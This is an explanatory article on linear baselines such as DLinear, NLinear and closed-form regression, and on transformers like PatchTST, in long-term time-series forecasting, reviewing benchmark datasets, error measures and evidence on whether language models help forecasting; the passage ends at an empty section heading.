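# DLinear and PatchTST as baselines for language-model forecasting of time series

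## The forecasting task, the standard datasets and the kinds of model compared

Time-series forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity, such as electricity demand or the number of flu patients, from past measurements. Statisticians have worked on it since the early twentieth century. Researchers began using neural networks much later, and in the last few years they have also built forecasters around large language models, which are neural networks pretrained on text. Some of these systems forecast well, which raises the question of whether the language model is the reason.

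A forecasting system built on a language model may score well even if the language model contributes nothing, because other parts of the system could account for its accuracy. One step rescales the incoming numbers, trained layers convert them into a form the language model accepts, and further layers convert its output back into numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasters left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Testing whether the language model helps in a given case requires comparing the system either with the same system minus its language model or with a much simpler model trained on the same data. DLinear, which consists of linear layers, and PatchTST, a small transformer that reads short segments of one series at a time, are common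 choices for the simpler model.

### The task

A dataset consists of C series, or channels, recorded at the same equally spaced moments. The forecaster receives the last L values of every channel (the look-back window) and predicts the next T (the horizon). *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DLinear, uses this notation; many later papers use H instead of T. In the Electricity dataset, each channel is one customer's hourly consumption, and C is 321. With L = 336 (two weeks) and T = 96 (four days), a model predicts 30,816 values from 107,856.

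A model can produce T future values in two ways. An iterated forecaster is trained to predict only the next step, so it adds each prediction to its input as if it were an observation and predicts again until it has T values. A direct forecaster outputs all T values at once and is trained to minimise the error over all of them together.

Iteration lets errors accumulate, since every prediction after the first depends partly on earlier predictions. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) illustrates this with a series in which each value equals the previous one times a constant φ, plus noise. The iterated forecast h steps ahead is the last observation times the estimated φ to the power h. If φ is 0.99 and the estimate is 1.01, the forecast after one step differs from the best possible forecast by 2 per cent of the last observed value. The difference grows to 2.2 times that value after 96 steps and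 almost 1,300 times after 720. The paper overstates the problem by describing such divergence as the general rule. With an estimate of 0.97, the error would peak at about 0.39 times the last value after some 54 steps and then fade, because the best possible forecast and the estimated one both decay to zero.

The effect also appears in real networks. In *Informer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested their transformer with direct output and then with step-by-step output on an hourly series of oil temperatures. At a horizon of 336 steps, the two versions had nearly the same mean squared error, 0.207 and 0.201. At 480 steps, the direct version had an error of 0.198 and the step-by-step version 0.392.

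Direct forecasting is not always better than iterated forecasting. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, analyse a linear model that predicts the next value as b₁ times the latest value plus b₂ times the one before. Feeding the prediction back once gives a two-step forecast with coefficients b₁² + b₂ and b₁b₂. Some choice of b₁ and b₂ produces any pair of coefficients that a direct two-step model could have, so the iterated model can express the same forecasts. However, iteration may amplify errors in the estimates of b₁ and b₂. When the team trained very small neural networks to forecast two steps ahead, far short of 96, the iterated version had the lower average error but varied more between training runs. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, treats the choice between the two strategies as an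 empirical question. DLinear and PatchTST forecast directly, while a chatbot writes one number after another, so a gap in performance between them may come from the strategy and have little to do with language.

### The nine datasets

Most of the comparisons use some or all of nine public datasets. ETT stands for "electricity transformer temperature", where "transformer" means the electrical device, not the neural network.

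| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of two electrical transformers in China | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same, at a finer interval | 7 | 69,680 | 15 minutes |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual customers | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
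| Weather | Meteorological readings in Germany | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange-Rate | Exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |
| ILI | Influenza-like illness in the United States | 7 | 966 | 1 week |

The figures come from Zeng and colleagues, except the sampling interval for the two ETTm sets, which is corrected here from the 5 minutes in their table to 15. Their appendix gives 15 minutes, and the ETTm sets have exactly four times as many steps as the hourly ETTh sets.

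The usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, or 24, 36, 48 and 60 for the much shorter ILI series. Researchers call this long-term forecasting, but the time covered varies widely by dataset: 96 steps are four days on Electricity, one day on ETTm1, sixteen hours on Weather and more than three months on Exchange-Rate. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, reserve "long-term" for months or years, and by that standard most of these tasks are short-term. Older results also need care, because the *Informer* experiments used other horizons and a different "Weather" dataset, from nearly 1,600 places in the United States.

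Researchers split each dataset chronologically into three parts. They train a model on the first part, choose its settings on the second (validation) and score it on the third (test). For the ETT sets, these parts last 12, 4 and 4 months; for the others, they are 70, 10 and 20 per cent of the series. Each month counts as 30 days, as *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks For Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) specifies, so the benchmark uses 14,400 of the 17,420 hours in ETTh1. Researchers test forecasters that contain a language model in the same way. *Markovian Linguistic-Temporal Bridge* (2025), which describes one, uses seven of the nine datasets with these proportions.

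Within each part, a window slides forward one step at a time and yields one example at every position, so many examples are nearly identical. The first test windows may take their inputs from the validation period, but the values to be forecast always lie in the test period. The test part of ETTh1 has 2,880 hours, which gives 2,161 windows at T = 720 but only four non-overlapping stretches of 720 hours. ILI has 193 test weeks, which gives 134 windows at T = 60, only three of them non-overlapping. Small differences in error on such datasets are not very reliable. *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that retraining one model from three random starting points gave mean squared errors with a standard deviation of 0.0211 on ILI and 0.0129 on Exchange-Rate, compared with 0.0001 on Electricity.

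All nine datasets have several channels, but the channels apparently do little to help predict one another. In *MixBench-TS*, Abdelmalak, Putzke and colleagues (2026) trained a network called TSMixer with and without the layers that mix information across channels, using the nine datasets plus one on solar power. Mixing made the forecasts worse on all ten, raising the mean squared error by a median of 4.9 per cent. On ten other real datasets, which they had selected because mixing helped there, the median improvement was 1.7 per cent. They tested only one architecture, so another way of mixing might do better. Still, the results suggest that the standard datasets suit DLinear and PatchTST, which both forecast each channel from its own past alone.

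### Error measures and naive forecasts

Most papers report both mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors, and mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. If the true values are 2, 4 and 6 and a model forecasts 3, 4 and 3, it is off by 1, 0 and 3, so its MAE is 4/3, or 1.33, and its MSE is (1 + 0 + 9)/3, or 3.33. A second model that forecasts 4, 6 and 5 is off by 2, 2 and 1, which gives an MAE of 1.67 and an MSE of 3.00. The first model has the lower MAE but the higher MSE, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

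On a benchmark, researchers average the error over all test windows, channels and T steps, as *LagNet* (2026) shows in its formulas. This average makes sense only if the channels share a scale. Otherwise the errors for a factory that uses thousands of kilowatt-hours would outweigh those for a household that uses two. Researchers therefore standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They compute both on the training data only, so that no information about the test period leaks in. An error of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation in every channel.

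Standardising also gives the scores a rough reference point, because a model that always forecast the training mean, which is zero on this scale, would have an MSE of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. But the errors are no longer in units such as kilowatt-hours or degrees, and every channel counts equally, regardless of whether its forecast is useful.

Two naive forecasts need no training. One repeats the last observed value for the whole horizon. The other repeats the last season, so with hourly electricity data, the forecast for three o'clock tomorrow is the value at three o'clock today, or at the same hour a week earlier. *Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of an online textbook, notes that such methods are sometimes the best available.

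Zeng and colleagues ran the last-value forecast on all nine datasets. At T = 96, its MSE was 1.588 on Electricity, against 0.140 for DLinear, and 2.723 on Traffic, against 0.410. Both series follow a daily cycle, which a flat line misses, and a constant forecast of the mean would probably have done better. On Exchange-Rate, the last value and DLinear both scored 0.081 at T = 96, and DLinear had a large lead only at T = 720, with 0.643 against 0.823.

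In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, the paper that introduced PatchTST, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) left Exchange-Rate out of their tests because the best prediction of the next price in an efficient market is the current one. The tables of Zeng and colleagues don't include a seasonal forecast, although on Electricity and Traffic it should be much harder to beat than a forecast that repeats the last value.

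### Three kinds of large forecasting model

Most of the large models in these comparisons are transformers, neural networks that represent their input as a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention passes information between tokens by giving each one a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in the sequence. The weights come from comparing tokens in pairs, and closer matches get larger weights. A small network then processes each token separately.

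What a network learned before it was given a time series cannot be inferred from its architecture. The phrase "large models for forecasting" may mean any of three things.

Some systems use a text-pretrained language model as a backbone. New input layers convert segments of the series into vectors of the size the language model accepts, and new output layers convert its final vectors into a forecast. Training on the target dataset adjusts these layers and sometimes a small share of the language model's weights. The series does not have to be written as text. An experimenter can remove the backbone, retrain the remaining parts and compare the results.

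Other researchers prompt a chatbot or similar language model with the numbers themselves. LLMTime, an early example that Xu and colleagues describe, writes the series as digits separated by spaces and has an unmodified language model continue the string. Its forecasts are zero-shot, meaning that it needs no training on the dataset. PromptCast puts the numbers into a question in ordinary words. A prompted language model has no separate backbone to remove, so the evidence has to come from comparisons with other forecasters. Another concern is that the model's pretraining data may already contain the values it has to forecast, since all nine datasets are public.

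Time-series foundation models, such as Chronos and TimesFM, are large networks pretrained on many time series rather than on text. They too can forecast a new dataset zero-shot. They borrow designs from language modelling. Chronos, for example, sorts numerical values into a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model has a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. But they are not language models, and Xu and colleagues' table lists the language model's role in them as "None". A good result for Chronos is therefore no evidence that pretraining on text helps. It makes the case for a language model harder to prove, because these specialised models are far smaller than the leading language models, and Xu and colleagues argue that any proposed language component should clearly outperform them.

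In most comparisons, DLinear and PatchTST start from random weights and learn only from the training part of the dataset on which they will be tested, so they belong to none of these groups.

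## DLinear: a linear model that beat five transformers

Between 2019 and 2022, a succession of transformers for long-term forecasting set new records on the standard datasets. Zeng and colleagues hypothesised that most of the gains came from direct forecasting. From Informer onwards, the transformers forecast directly, while the other models in the same experiments forecast iteratively, so a transformer could win even if its attention layers contributed nothing.

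To test this, they built the simplest direct forecaster they could, a single linear layer, and compared it and two variants with five transformers: LogTrans, Informer, Autoformer, Pyraformer and FEDformer. (The version published in 2023 omits LogTrans.) If a linear layer does as well as a transformer, attention can't explain the transformer's lead over the older models. The experiment does not measure how much direct forecasting adds. That would require testing one model with both kinds of output, as Zhou and colleagues did with Informer.

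Zeng and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to doubt attention. Attention compares tokens without regard to their position, so if two tokens swap places, their outputs swap places too and otherwise stay the same. Transformers compensate by adding position information to the tokens before the first layer, but the team argues that some information about order is inevitably lost. This matters less for text, because a sentence usually keeps much of its meaning when a few words move. A single electricity reading means very little, and most of what a forecaster can use lies in the order of the readings. "Inevitably" is too strong, since position information could in principle preserve the order completely. The team ran several experiments to test whether these particular transformers made use of it.

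### Linear, DLinear and NLinear

The basic model, Linear, computes the forecast for one channel as

x̂ = Wx,

where x is the column of the last L values and W is a matrix of weights with T rows and L columns. Each row produces one future step as a weighted sum of the whole window. In practice the layer also adds a constant, called a bias, to each step. Both naive forecasts are special cases. A matrix with ones in its last column and zeros elsewhere repeats the last value, and a matrix with its ones 24 columns further back for each hour of the first day repeats yesterday. Training can find these solutions or better ones.

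All channels share the same matrix W, so on Electricity it is trained on every customer's data, but the forecast for each customer uses only that customer's history.

DLinear first splits the input window into a trend, which is the window's moving average, and a remainder, which is the window minus the trend. Each part passes through its own linear layer of size T by L, and DLinear adds the two outputs. The moving average is 25 steps wide, as in Autoformer, from which DLinear takes the idea. On hourly data, 25 steps is about one day, so the average smooths away most of the daily cycle, which stays in the remainder. On the 15-minute ETT sets, 25 steps covers only about six hours.

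Suppose L = 4, T = 2, the moving average has width 3, and the window is 3, 9, 6, 12. DLinear repeats the first and last values, giving 3, 3, 9, 6, 12, 12, so that there is one average for each original value. The averages of neighbouring triples are 5, 6, 9 and 10. Subtracting this trend from the window leaves a remainder of −2, 3, −3 and 2.

Suppose the trend layer has learned to extend the line through the last two trend values. Its weights are (0, 0, −1, 2) for the first future step and (0, 0, −2, 3) for the second, so it outputs 2 × 10 − 9 = 11 and 3 × 10 − 2 × 9 = 12. Suppose also that the remainder layer averages the values two and four steps earlier. Its weights are (½, 0, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 0, ½), so it outputs −2.5 and 2.5. The forecast for each step is the sum of the two layers' outputs, which gives 8.5 and 14.5.

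If the series keeps rising by 6 and falling by 3, the true values will be 9 and 15, so both forecasts are half a unit too low. A single linear layer with weights (−1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 2) would have predicted both correctly. Because a moving average is a weighted sum, DLinear reduces to ordinary linear regression, and the decomposition does not let it express anything that Linear cannot.

The third model, NLinear, subtracts the last value of the window from every value, applies one linear layer and adds the last value back. In the example, the window becomes −9, −3, −6, 0. The single-layer weights just given turn this into −3 and 3, and adding 12 gives 9 and 15. Raising every value in the window by 100 raises NLinear's forecast by 100, whatever its weights. Linear has this property only when each row of weights sums to 1. The subtraction therefore helps when a series has drifted to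 a level that was rare in the training data.

These models have few parameters. Each of DLinear's two layers has T × L weights and T biases. With L = 96 and T = 720, that makes 2 × 720 × 96 = 138,240 weights and 1,440 biases. The total is 139,680 parameters, which matches the 139.7 thousand that Zeng and colleagues report. FEDformer has 20.68 million in the same setting, about 148 times as many. The number of channels does not affect DLinear's count, since all channels share the layers. Zeng and colleagues also found that most of the transformers designed to reduce attention's computation took at least as much time and used at least as many parameters in practice as an ordinary transformer with direct output.

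### The scores

In the main comparison at T = 96, DLinear had an MSE of 0.140 on Electricity, 27 per cent below FEDformer's 0.193. On Traffic, its MSE was 0.410, 30 per cent below FEDformer's 0.587. The two were almost equal on ETTh1, at 0.375 and 0.376. Zeng and colleagues reported a typical improvement of 20 to 50 per cent over FEDformer, the strongest of the transformers, and concluded that their linear models outperformed the transformers "in all cases, and often by a large margin".

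On Exchange-Rate, the last-value forecast matched DLinear at T = 96 and also beat every transformer, the best of them by around 45 per cent. The DLinear paper attributes this to the transformers fitting sudden, noisy changes in the training data and so predicting trends that did not occur. Since a forecast with no trained parameters was enough to beat the transformers, DLinear's win on this dataset is weak evidence for linear layers.

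"In all cases" also refers to the best of the three linear models in each comparison, not always DLinear. Choosing the best of three after seeing the scores gives the linear models a small advantage, and the variants can differ a great deal. *TFB* (2024), a benchmark that includes 14 forecasting methods on these nine datasets and others, reports an MSE on ETTh2 at T = 720 of 0.766 for DLinear, 0.396 for NLinear and 0.479 for FEDformer. Across its results for the nine datasets and four horizons, DLinear had a lower MSE than FEDformer in 34 of 36 comparisons, losing only on ETTh2 at the two longest horizons. NLinear had a lower MSE than FEDformer in all 36. The main ranking therefore also appears in a separate set of experiments, but a paper that uses DLinear as its only linear baseline may be using the weaker variant.

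### What the transformers did with their input

To find out why, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the models benefited from more history. A model that can find useful patterns in the past should improve with a longer look-back window, or at least not get worse. They fixed the horizon at 720 steps and varied the window from 24 to 720. The linear models improved markedly as the window grew, while the transformers stayed about the same or got worse. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the transformers overfitted noise when given longer sequences. This finding applies to the designs and settings they tested. PatchTST, a transformer that appeared later the same year, does benefit from longer windows.

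In a related test, the transformers predicted the same 720 steps from either the 96 steps immediately before them or the 96 steps before those. The older window made the forecasts only slightly worse. The researchers take this to mean that forecasts so far ahead depend mainly on a stable trend and cycle, and only a little on the most recent movements. They add that a model needs few parameters to describe such patterns, which would explain why a small one is enough.

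To test more directly whether order matters to each model, they changed the order of the input in two ways. One test shuffled all the values in the window at random, and the other swapped the window's first and second halves. They ran each test five times.

On Exchange-Rate at T = 96, randomly shuffling the input raised Linear's MSE from 0.080 to 0.133, while FEDformer's went from 0.161 to 0.160. Averaged over the four horizons, Linear's error rose by 27 per cent, and the errors of FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer changed by about a tenth of one per cent. A forecaster that does equally well on shuffled exchange rates cannot be relying on which value came last. This is probably why the transformers lost to the last-value forecast, which uses only that value. Swapping the two halves of the input raised Linear's error even more, by 47 per cent on average, presumably because it put values from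 weeks earlier where the latest ones normally go.

On ETTh1, by contrast, shuffling raised the average error by 81 per cent for Linear, 73 per cent for FEDformer and 57 per cent for Autoformer, but by only 2 per cent for Informer. (The published table appears to list Informer's individual scores under the wrong datasets, though the averages are consistent once the scores are switched back.) Swapping the halves raised no model's error by more than about 5 per cent. Judging by the scores, the window was probably 96 hours, so swapping moves each half by 48 hours and keeps the daily cycle in phase. A model that relies on the time of day would be barely affected.

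Zeng and colleagues read these results as evidence that transformers do not preserve order well. The numbers support that for Informer on both datasets, but for FEDformer and Autoformer only on Exchange-Rate. On ETTh1, a model whose error rises by 73 per cent when its input is out of order was clearly using the order. The team attributes the difference to the parts of FEDformer and Autoformer that detect periodic patterns, which were designed specifically for time series. Informer's results show that attention with position information did not guarantee sensitivity to order.

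In the most elaborate experiment, the team simplified Informer in three steps. They first replaced each attention layer with a linear layer. They then removed the other components, such as the small networks that process each token, leaving only the input embedding and linear layers. Finally, they reduced the model to a single linear layer. The table gives the MSE at each stage.

| Dataset | Version | T = 96 | T = 192 | T = 336 | T = 720 |
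|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-Rate | Informer | 0.847 | 1.204 | 1.672 | 2.478 |
| Exchange-Rate | Attention replaced | 1.003 | 0.979 | 1.498 | 2.102 |
| Exchange-Rate | Embedding and linear layers | 0.173 | 0.443 | 1.288 | 2.026 |
| Exchange-Rate | Linear | 0.084 | 0.155 | 0.301 | 0.763 |
| ETTh1 | Informer | 0.865 | 1.008 | 1.107 | 1.181 |
| ETTh1 | Attention replaced | 0.613 | 0.759 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
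| ETTh1 | Embedding and linear layers | 0.454 | 0.686 | 0.821 | 1.051 |
| ETTh1 | Linear | 0.400 | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.515 |

Most removals improved accuracy. Replacing attention alone, the experiment's most direct test of attention, lowered the error in seven of the eight cases and raised it on Exchange-Rate at T = 96. The second simplification raised the error on ETTh1 at T = 720. The largest drops in error on Exchange-Rate came later, when other components were removed.

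How much this experiment proves depends on whether Informer was working properly. On Exchange-Rate at T = 96, *TFB* reports an MSE of 0.122 for Informer, about a seventh of the 0.847 in the table above. That is about one and a half times Linear's 0.084, rather than ten times. At T = 720, Informer beats DLinear in *TFB*, with an MSE of 0.615 against 0.801. The ETTh1 results change much less, with Informer at 0.709 and DLinear at 0.371 for T = 96. The ETTh1 half of the experiment is therefore more trustworthy. The Exchange-Rate half may mainly show that removing parts from a badly fitted model improves it.

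Two smaller experiments tested possible explanations for the transformers' poor results. One explanation was that they lacked information about time. On Traffic at T = 96, removing the position information raised Informer's MSE from 0.719 to 1.035. Informer therefore relied on it there, even though shuffling the values on the other datasets made little difference. FEDformer did slightly better without it, with an MSE of 0.587 instead of 0.597. FEDformer and Autoformer also receive timestamps, such as the hour and the day of the week. Without position information or timestamps, Autoformer did much worse at long horizons, and its MSE at T = 720 rose from 0.638 to 1.300.

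The other possible explanation for the transformers' poor results is that the datasets are too small for them. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training FEDformer and Autoformer on a single year of Traffic, 8,760 hours, instead of the usual 12,281. The error fell in seven of eight cases, with FEDformer's going from 0.587 to 0.568 at T = 96. They infer that the amount of training data was not limiting the transformers' accuracy. But cutting a small dataset by less than a third cannot show what a hundred times more data would do. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that the error may have fallen because a whole year contains cleaner patterns than a year and a fraction.

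### The unequal look-back windows

In the main comparison, the linear models used the last 336 time steps as input, while the transformers used only the last 96. On hourly data, this gave DLinear two weeks of history and FEDformer four days. Electricity and Traffic follow weekly patterns, so the longer history could explain part of DLinear's lead on them.

Zeng and colleagues explain in their appendix that linear models underfit when the window is short and transformers tend to overfit when it is long, so they report each kind of model at the length that suits it better. This is a reasonable way to choose a model for practical use, since a practitioner can give each model as much history as it can handle, but it is a poor test of whether attention is worse than a linear layer at processing the same information.

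The paper reports enough results at L = 96 to check two datasets. In the table below, Linear's ETTh1 scores come from the Informer experiment and FEDformer's come from the main comparison. Both models' Exchange-Rate scores come from the shuffling experiment, with the input in its original order.

| Horizon | ETTh1, Linear | ETTh1, FEDformer | Exchange-Rate, Linear | Exchange-Rate, FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
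| 96 | 0.400 | 0.376 | 0.080 | 0.161 |
| 192 | 0.438 | 0.420 | 0.162 | 0.274 |
| 336 | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.286 | 0.439 |
| 720 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.806 | 1.122 |

With equal input windows, FEDformer leads on ETTh1 at every horizon, by 2 to 6 per cent. In a second set of ETTh1 scores, from the shuffling experiment, it leads by 5 to 10 per cent. These margins are modest and the test period has few independent stretches, but FEDformer leads in all eight comparisons. The claim that the linear models win "in all cases" therefore depends on their longer input window. On Exchange-Rate, Linear also wins clearly with 96 steps, although repeating the last value beats the transformers there too.

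Results on two datasets don't show what would happen on the other seven. *TFB* doesn't show this either, because its results table has one score per method, dataset and horizon and does not separate out the effect of the window. The general remedy is to choose the window for each model as carefully as any other setting. Abdelmalak (2025) recommends this in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, calling the look-back window a critical hyperparameter (a setting researchers fix before training). Zeng's team did allow for the difference between the two kinds of model, but used only one window length for each kind throughout the main comparison.

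Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, posted a more direct challenge titled *Transformer 模型能够有效地进行时间序列预测 (使用 Autoformer)* ("Transformers can forecast time series effectively (using Autoformer)"). The post compares DLinear with a version of Autoformer that handles one series at a time, using the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a model's average error by that of a naive forecast on the training data. Autoformer had the lower error on all three datasets: 0.910 against 0.965 on Traffic, 0.751 against 0.831 on Electricity and 1.087 against 1.690 on Exchange-Rate. The Exchange-Rate result is the most surprising, because the transformers did worst on that dataset in the original paper.

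The post's scores are not comparable with Zeng's because they use a different measure and a different form of the transformer. Feeding Autoformer one series at a time may have helped it, since the standard version combines all channels at each time step and DLinear never does. However, Zeng and colleagues also ran single-series tests on the ETT datasets, and the linear models won those by a large margin. Still, the post makes it hard to claim that a linear layer beats these transformers in every reasonable setup.

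*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* objects that earlier transformers were compared with iterated baselines, so their large wins did not show that attention was responsible. The objection does not depend on the length of the input window, because Linear came within a few per cent of FEDformer on ETTh1 with the same 96 steps of history and a tiny fraction of the parameters. Anyone proposing a more complicated direct forecaster therefore has to compare it with a simple direct one.

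The evidence against transformers in general is much weaker. The team limits its conclusion to the existing benchmarks, and the ranking can change on other data. On PEMS08, a road-traffic dataset outside the usual nine, *TFB* reports an error of 0.119 for a transformer called Crossformer and 0.241 for DLinear at T = 96. The five designs also don't represent all transformers, since they came before PatchTST, with which Nie and colleagues answered the paper within months.

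## Why the linear variants are nearly the same model

Linear, DLinear and NLinear can score very differently on the same data. On ETTh2 at T = 720, *TFB* reports an error for DLinear almost twice that of NLinear. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, worked out which forecasts each design can produce and found that all three are linear regression, some with a mild constraint on the weights. Large gaps between their scores must therefore come from that constraint or from training.

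### The moving average as a matrix

A moving average is a weighted sum, so a matrix A can compute it. For a window of four values and an average of width three, the rows of A are (2, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 2), all divided by 3. The 2s come from repeating the first and last values. DLinear's trend is then Ax and its remainder is (I − A)x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. With weights W₁ for the trend layer and W₂ for the remainder layer, the forecast is

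x̂ = W₁Ax + W₂(I − A)x = (W₁A + W₂(I − A))x,

plus the two layers' biases, which add up to one bias. The expression in brackets is a single matrix with T rows and L columns, so every DLinear model is also a Linear model. The reverse holds too. For any matrix W, setting W₁ = W₂ = W makes the terms with A cancel and leaves Wx.

In the earlier example, the first future step had weights (0, 0, −1, 2) on the trend and (½, 0, ½, 0) on the remainder. Multiplying these out gives weights of (1/6, −2/3, 2/3, 5/6) on the window itself. These weights produce the same forecast of 8.5 when applied to 3, 9, 6, 12.

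The split can still affect training. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, derive the same equivalence and point out that using two layers changes the path the optimiser takes through the same set of models.

### What normalisation changes

NLinear subtracts the last input value before applying its linear layer and adds it back afterwards. If the layer gives the earlier values weights w₁ to w_{L−1} for a given future step, the last value ends up with weight 1 − (w₁ + … + w_{L−1}), so the weights for that step always sum to one. Toner and Darlow show that NLinear can represent any linear map with this property, so it is linear regression with one constraint per future step.

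Constraining the weights to sum to one helps NLinear when a series drifts. Suppose an unconstrained regression has learned weights that sum to 0.9, which is reasonable if high values in the training data tended to fall back towards the mean. The series then settles three standard deviations above its training mean. Ignoring the bias, the regression forecasts 2.7 instead of 3 in every window, while weights that sum to one give the correct forecast of 3.

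Instance normalisation subtracts the window's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and reverses both steps on the forecast. With a linear layer in between, this gives

x̂ = σ(W(x − μ)/σ + b) + μ = W(x − μ) + μ + σb.

The division cancels everywhere except in the bias, which now grows with the window's standard deviation, σ. The weights on the original values again sum to one. Ait Yahia and colleagues note that σ, which is not a linear function of the window, is the only non-linear part of most "linear" forecasters.

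RLinear and FITS also belong to this family. RLinear uses instance normalisation with a learned scale and shift, which add nothing when there is a single channel. FITS transforms the window into frequencies, applies a linear layer and transforms the result back. It can represent every linear map if the window has at least T − 2 steps and no filter removes the high frequencies.

### Solving for the weights directly

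Researchers usually train these models by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. Linear regression doesn't need it. If the rows of a matrix X hold the training windows and the rows of Y hold the values that followed, the weights with the smallest squared error on the training data are

(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

For a window of one value and no bias, the least-squares weight is the sum of each input times its target, divided by the sum of the squared inputs. Two training examples in which 1 is followed by 2, and 2 by 3, give a weight of (2 + 6)/(1 + 4) = 1.6. This calculation needs no learning rate or random starting point. The normalised models have a similar solution after some preparation of the data.

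The squared error is a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. When Toner and Darlow trained four normalised variants on ETTh1, the weights of all four moved towards the closed-form solution, though at different speeds.

The main test used the standard datasets except ILI, with the four usual horizons and a window of 720 steps, for a total of 32 settings. Each model was trained for 50 passes through the data with a fixed learning rate, and the version with the lowest validation error was kept. This was repeated at least three times. A closed-form solution had the lowest error of any model in 23 of the 32 settings, or about 72 per cent.

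The margins are mostly small and depend on normalisation. With instance normalisation, the closed-form solution beat DLinear by 0.4 to 3.2 per cent in 28 of 32 settings, all except the four on Exchange-Rate. Without it, the closed-form solution won 17, tied three and lost 12, with all the losses on ETTm2, ETTh2 and Exchange-Rate. Equivalent models can still produce very different results, as they did on ETTh2 at T = 720.

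| Model | MSE without instance normalisation | MSE with instance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 0.900 | 0.380 |
| FITS | 0.971 | 0.377 |
| DLinear | 0.664 | 0.384 |
| Linear (RLinear when normalised) | 0.619 | 0.384 |

The four models in the middle column can represent exactly the same forecasts and had the same data and window, so only differences in training can explain why their errors range from 0.619 to 0.971. The closed-form solution fits the training data best but has the second-highest error. This is probably because the test period differs from the training period, and stopping early kept DLinear and Linear from fitting the training data too closely. Normalising the input almost removes the differences. The same model with normalised input has an error of 0.384, so DLinear's 0.664 is poor evidence about the limits of linear forecasting.

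On Traffic, by contrast, better training would hardly help. At T = 96, all the models, normalised or not, scored between 0.385 and 0.387, so DLinear was already about as good as an unregularised linear map gets with that window. Toner and Darlow suggest that linear models may be too simple for the larger datasets.

### Ridge regression with tuned preprocessing

Ridge regression penalizes large weights, and its solution is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted it to the same eight datasets with the window's mean removed, and chose λ on the validation data. At T = 96, the MSE was 0.133 on Electricity and 0.385 on Traffic. They also tested a seasonal forecast that repeats the last day, which the original DLinear comparison had left out. Its MSE was 0.321 on Electricity and 1.217 on Traffic, so the regression had learned much more than the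 daily cycle.

Many of the weights in the full matrix were unnecessary. The team also fitted a restricted version that predicts each hour of the day from the same hour on the previous 30 days, using the same weights for all 24 hours. For a four-day forecast, this takes 4 × 30 = 120 weights, compared with 69,120 in the full matrix. On ETTh1, the restricted version had an MSE of 0.371 and the full matrix had an MSE of 0.373.

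Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, tuned the steps around the regression by searching over window length, normalisation, ridge penalty and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training data). The best window length depended strongly on the series, and longer horizons did not always need more history. Their fitted curve implies a window about 2.5 times as long at T = 720 as at T = 96 on ETTm2, but about a third shorter at T = 720 on Traffic and Exchange-Rate.

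The search almost always selected normalisation by the most recent part of the window rather than the whole window. NLinear is the extreme case, subtracting only the last value. The best settings also often differed between series in the same dataset, so the best arrangement ranged from one model for all channels to a separate model for each.

The next table compares their test errors, which appear to be for T = 96, with Toner and Darlow's results at that horizon.

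| Dataset | DLinear, gradient training | Closed form with instance normalisation | Tuned ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.380 | 0.375 | 0.369 |
| ETTh2 | 0.276 | 0.270 | 0.268 |
| ETTm1 | 0.311 | 0.307 | 0.297 |
| ETTm2 | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.160 |
| Electricity | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| Traffic | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.379 |
| Weather | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.081 |

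Tuning lowers the closed-form error by up to 6 per cent. The largest gain is on Exchange-Rate, where the tuned model only matches a forecast that repeats the last value. Even so, Huang and colleagues report that their models beat the transformers, feed-forward networks and convolutional networks in their comparison on six of the eight datasets. The leading models differ so little that a few per cent from preprocessing can change their ranking.

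*Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that carefully tuned linear regression outperformed the time-series foundation model Chronos Base and the transformer iTransformer on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for foundation models. DLinear is a common simple baseline on GIFT-Eval, and this result means that beating it there is a low bar. Regression is still not a substitute for Chronos, which forecasts zero-shot.

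### OLinear and vLinear

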